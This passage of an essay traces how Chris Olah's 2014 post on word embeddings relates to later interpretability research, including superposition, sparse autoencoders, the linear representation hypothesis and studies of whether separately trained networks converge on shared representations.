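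A second Google system, which Norouzi and colleagues (2013) describe in *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings*, left the classifier unchanged. If the classifier assigns a picture a 70% probability of being a wolf and a 30% probability of being a fox, the system places the picture at 0.7 times the "wolf" vector plus 0.3 times the "fox" vector and searches for new labels nearby.

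Olah summed up the Google results more carefully than the Stanford one, saying that pictures of unknown classes reach "the right neighborhood", a claim the evidence supports. He compared this to a person who has never seen an armadillo or an Aesculapian snake but can tell which is which from a rough idea of the two animals. He also thought analogies should allow something stronger, so that a system that knows what a queen looks like could work out what a king looks like by adding a beard, but he gave no experiment for this.

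### Sentences, and Bottou's idea of reasoning

The last part of the post is about whole sentences. R takes a fixed number of words, so Olah described another module from Bottou's essay, the association module A, which merges two vectors into one of the same length. The result can go back into A, so the network can build up "((the cat) (sat (on (the mat))))" pair by pair, following the grammar. Such networks are called recursive. Olah hoped that a dissociation module D could recover a sentence from its vector. One could then encode a sentence in English and decode it in another language. He warned that this was "very very difficult".

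Bottou's larger aim for these modules was reasoning, which he defined as "algebraically manipulating previously acquired knowledge in order to answer a new question". He thought that reusing a trained module was already a rudimentary form of it. One of his examples was identifying people from photographs. Labelled faces are hard to collect, but two faces in the same photograph almost certainly belong to different people, and two faces in successive video frames probably belong to the same person. One can therefore use such pairs to train a module P, which describes a face, together with a second module that decides whether two faces match. A classifier that uses P's descriptions then needs far fewer labelled faces. The word table W has the same role in Collobert's system.

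This is a generous definition of reasoning, because in both examples an engineer decides which modules to connect and the system only carries out the plan. Bottou acknowledged that most such combinations were ad hoc and that researchers had paid little attention to the rules for making them. He meant A and D to give the system more operations, and compared them to the operations in the programming language Lisp that join two items into a pair and take the pair apart. One can build any tree from such pairs. He suggested that, with vectors, another module might turn the representation of a present-tense sentence into that of the same sentence in the past tense.

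His evidence that A captured the meaning of phrases was weak. It came from Etter's experiments, in which the nearest neighbours of "two men" included "three men" and "two children", and those of "red house" included "black house" and "french house". But 17 of the 20 neighbours that Bottou lists share a word with the original phrase, so averaging the word vectors might have given much the same result.

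Bottou later gave up on part of the idea. In a note on his website, last changed in 2016, he wrote that the shape of a recursive network has "very little impact" on how well it represents sentences. Merging the words from left to right works about as well as following the grammar. He cited a 2013 study of sentiment by Scheible and Schütze and a broader comparison by Li and colleagues from 2015, and concluded that networks would not discover sentence structure this way "without a new idea". The lo-tho review had made a similar point in 2014, noting that a simpler method, Paragraph Vector, had beaten recursive networks at judging sentiment.

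This weakens Olah's case for merging words along the branches of a tree, but his hope of encoding a sentence and decoding it in another language didn't depend on trees. The most recent progress he mentioned was a 2014 model by Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues that encoded English phrases by processing their words in sequence, then decoded them into French.

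## How far did the post influence later interpretability research?

There is only modest evidence that Olah's 2014 post was an important source for interpretability, which is research into what the internal states of a trained network represent and compute. Olah became one of the field's leading researchers, first at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic. He cited the post himself in 2015, and so did a writer on AI safety. His later papers return to several of its themes, but he and his co-authors usually trace those themes to other work, above all to word2vec's analogies.

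### Two early uses of the post

Olah's *Visualizing Representations* (2015) refers readers to the post for more on word embeddings, but his aim had changed to looking inside networks to see what they were doing. One of his examples was a system by Sutskever and colleagues that does what he had hoped for in the 2014 post. One network turns an English sentence into a vector, and a second network writes a French sentence from it. Olah drew a t-SNE map of these vectors and found that they grouped sentences mainly by first word, not by meaning. He suggested this was because he had taken the vectors just as the system was about to write its first French word.

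He also proposed a way to compare networks. Two networks can have the same representation in different arrangements, for instance with two units swapped or the whole space rotated. Neither change affects the distances between points, so for each network he recorded the distance between the vectors of every pair of images in the same set. Two networks with the same table of distances place the same images close together, even if none of their individual numbers match. Researchers can use this method to ask whether two equally accurate models work similarly inside.

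Kaj Sotala (2015), in *Concept Safety*, used the post in an argument about AI safety. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had considered controlling an AI with rules such as "stay within this lead box here", but worried that a machine might interpret such concepts differently from people. Sotala discussed the hypothesis that for a given task and kind of data, there is a best way to organise the data, which learners will tend to find. Machines and people might then form similar concepts. As evidence, he quoted three long passages from Olah, on how word vectors gain useful properties as a side effect of training, on the bilingual space, and on pictures of unknown classes. He also repeated Olah's mistake about where the cat pictures landed.

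Sotala anticipated the objection that vectors learned from human text will naturally reflect how humans see the world. He called it fair and described the results as only "mildly suggestive". In the comments, he added that the argument also assumes that the same organisation is best for both brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He doubted that the first assumption was literally true.

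He proposed a test modelled on the bilingual experiment: record a person's brain activity and an AI's internal state for the same concepts, align the two spaces, and check whether the person's representation of "cat" can be used to find the AI's. There was already some evidence that concepts align between people. Shinkareva and colleagues had trained a program on brain scans of people reading the names of tools and dwellings. The program could then tell whether a person left out of the training was looking at drawings of tools or of dwellings, and this worked for 8 of 12 participants.

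Before the post gave him evidence, Sotala had already suggested, in the abstract he posted in *My new paper*, that the brain forms concepts by a fairly small set of rules, which an AI might copy. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Kaj Sotala*, lists a recommended grant of $20,000 for him to study this, with a particular interest in deep learning.

The post came up again in October 2015, in the discussion under *New essay summarizing some of my latest thoughts on AI safety*. A critic wrote that no paper had convincingly shown networks learning "natural" representations, and proposed four tests. A natural representation should work on other data of the same kind, transfer to new kinds of data, and withstand image changes that people can't see. It should also get worse if one scrambles its numbers with a random invertible linear transformation. A commenter, apparently Sotala, quoted Olah's passage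 on images and words as progress on the first two tests, and accepted that many current models failed the third.

Word vectors fail the fourth test. Each unit in Collobert's scorer uses a word's vector v only through inner products a·v with its weights. Replacing every v with Mv and every a with (M⁻¹)ᵀa, for any invertible matrix M, leaves all the scores unchanged, so none of a vector's 50 numbers has to be meaningful by itself. The transformation can change the distances between words, but it preserves analogies, because M·king − M·man = M·(king − man), so equal differences remain equal. Other commenters replied that a representation can be natural even if a scrambled version works equally well, and that units with a nonlinear step, such as clipping, make some directions special. The critic largely accepted the second point.

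Sotala later connected his project with the natural abstraction hypothesis of John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, which holds, roughly, that the world has natural categories that many different learners will find. In a comment to Wentworth, Sotala said he had pursued "a very similar idea" but hadn't known how to test it. He had also come to think that concepts depend heavily on the task. For example, traditional sailors in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia navigate by tracking a third, sometimes imaginary, island against the stars, a method Western anthropologists had great difficulty understanding. Wentworth answered that a mind's values affect which abstractions it uses but not which ones are available. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Wentworth got his idea from Sotala or from Olah's post.

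### Themes in Olah's later papers

In the work that made circuits a research programme, Olah studied image networks. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, examined single units and connections in InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They made three claims, which they called speculative:

- Networks are built from features, such as a curve or a dog's floppy ear, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations (the outputs of its units).
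- The weights between features form circuits, which people can read as meaningful algorithms.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks, a claim they called universality.

In the 2014 post, Olah had argued that training produces useful representations. These later claims go much further, since a representation can be useful without having parts that people can understand. The evidence for universality was thin, and the researchers called it anecdotal. They had found detectors for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in four well-known image networks and in some networks trained on different photographs.

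The reference list includes one of Mikolov's word2vec papers, cited among several examples of meaningful features, but not the 2014 post or anything by Collobert and Weston. In the acknowledgements, the team says that all its work on InceptionV1 is indebted to Alex Mordvintsev's early explorations of vision models.

Word embeddings have a larger part in the work of Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, with Olah as a co-author and main writer. The paper sets out the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, the layer's activation vector is

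x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …,

where Wᵢ is the direction for feature i. The first evidence the researchers list is the "famous result" that king − man + woman gives queen, which they credit to Mikolov, Yih and Zweig. Again, the 57 references include neither the 2014 post nor Collobert and Weston. That is not a complete record of influence, since authors who publish on the web can link to a post without listing it.

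One argument in the paper closely resembles Olah's from 2014. Elhage and colleagues suggest that representing features as separate directions lets a network apply what it learns from one example to quite different ones. Training on "the wall is blue" could help with "the ceiling is red" in this way. They associate the view especially with Yoshua Bengio, so the argument predates the post.

### From word vectors to sparse dictionaries

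The paper's main subject is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. In one example, a small network compresses five features into two numbers and then recovers them. If all five are usually present, it keeps only the two most important. If each is absent 90% of the time, it keeps all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Suppose these directions have length 1 and only the first feature is present, with strength 1. The inner products with the five directions are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from all of them and setting negative results to zero removes the false readings. It also reduces the true reading to 0.69, but the network can correct this by using longer vectors. When several features are present at once, their readings interfere, so the method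 works well only if features are rare.

If language models store features this way, researchers need a method for separating them. One method had already been tried on word vectors. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2016), argued that the vector for an ambiguous word such as "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its separate senses. To find the senses, they used sparse coding. This means looking for a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, … such that every word's vector v is close to

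a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …,

with nearly all the weights a equal to zero. They used about 2,000 directions and allowed each word at most five. In 2021, Adly Templeton applied sparse coding to word vectors in *Word Equations*, with the aim of making embeddings that people could interpret.

A sparse autoencoder does much the same for activations inside a language model. It is a small network that converts an activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, then rebuilds the vector from that list. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and too many non-zero entries in the list. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried this after reading an early account of the superposition results. They reported, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, that the method recovered almost exactly the features they had built into artificial data. Their first attempt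 on a small language model was inconclusive.

The method later worked on much larger models, and Templeton led one of Anthropic's main papers on it. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Olah wrote that the team had extracted 13 million features from a Claude model. Some represented San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about individual streets and small coffee shops. He estimated that the team had yet to find at least a hundred times as many features.

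Sparse coding of word vectors preceded this work but was not its only source. Olah and his colleagues had arrived at superposition by studying units in image models that respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The 2022 paper originally cited neither Arora nor Templeton, and in a later version the team thanks two colleagues for pointing out related work it had missed. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) credits the linear representation hypothesis to work by Mikolov (2013), Arora (2016) and Olah (2020), and does not mention the 2014 post.

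### Are features really directions?

One good test of the hypothesis used the board game Othello. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a language model to predict the next move in games of random legal moves. A small nonlinear network could predict from the model's activations which squares were empty, black or white, but a linear one could not. This looked like evidence against the hypothesis, but Olah suggested that the model might still be linear if it used different features.

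Neel Nanda then found those features, as he describes in a comment published by Elhage and colleagues. The model plays both colours in turn, and it represents each square as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear network could decode the board when the squares were labelled this way. Nanda could also edit the model's representation of the board by changing the activations along the directions he had found, and the model then made moves that were legal on the edited board.

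This is fairly strong support, because Olah made his prediction when the evidence was against it. But the example also shows why the hypothesis is hard to refute. As acknowledged in the 2022 paper, whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature, so a failed test may only mean that researchers looked for the wrong features.

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), later retitled *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, posed a more direct challenge. It argues that some features need several dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for such features. They grouped related dictionary directions and examined the part of the activations that each group accounted for. Some groups formed circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in order.

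Describing a point on a circle takes two numbers, the cosine and sine of its angle. With Monday at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday have the same cosine, so the cosine alone can't tell them apart. The researchers also tested whether models use these circles by asking questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When they moved a model's internal state around the circle, the model's answer changed as they had predicted.

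In his 2024 note, Olah accepted that the 2022 definition had been confusing because it combined the claim that each feature has a single dimension with the claim that features are linear in the mathematical sense. Linear here means that features' vectors can be added together and that lengthening a vector makes its feature stronger. Olah considered this second claim much more important, and wrote that if it were false, researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" on questions such as how to interpret weights. A circle of days can satisfy it, since each day still has its own direction. The new title of the Engels paper reflects the same distinction between the two claims.

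Other researchers question the linear representation hypothesis itself as well as its definition. The speaker in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* calls it "widely believed folk wisdom" and finds at least three different meanings for it in the literature. In the discussion of *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one commenter expects the strong version to be false, because people use neural networks precisely to learn strange functions they couldn't have thought of themselves. The essay's author replies that linearity and interpretability are separate questions, since a network could represent everything by directions that mean nothing to people, or represent understandable concepts in some more complicated way.

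### Do separately trained networks converge?

Olah's 2014 suggestion that two languages have a similar "shape" now has a much broader counterpart. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave about a thousand pictures to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, then listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. This is a stronger test than Olah's examples with images and words, because in those examples training had moved pictures towards the right words.

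The highest overlap was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and chance would give about 0.01. The models clearly have something in common, but most of the neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

Rishi Jha and colleagues found much closer agreement between text models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They trained a program to translate one model's text embeddings into another's without giving it any text that both models had embedded. They trained it to produce vectors that were hard to distinguish from the second model's own and that could be translated back to recover the originals. In the best cases, the cosine between the translated vector and the correct one reached 0.92, and the program could match more than 8,000 shuffled embeddings perfectly.

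This tests the idea of a common shape far better than the English–Chinese experiment, where the Chinese vectors began as averages of English ones. But the models had all learned from human text, often with similar designs, so the result can't show that any capable learner would arrive at the same representation. Sotala's critics could still object that the models had only learned how people describe the world.

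The most serious criticism concerns how similarity is measured. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić showed that making networks wider or deeper can raise their similarity scores even when they haven't become more alike. They corrected for this by repeatedly shuffling the pairing between items in the two networks and measuring how much similarity appeared by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall geometry disappeared. Vision and language models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.
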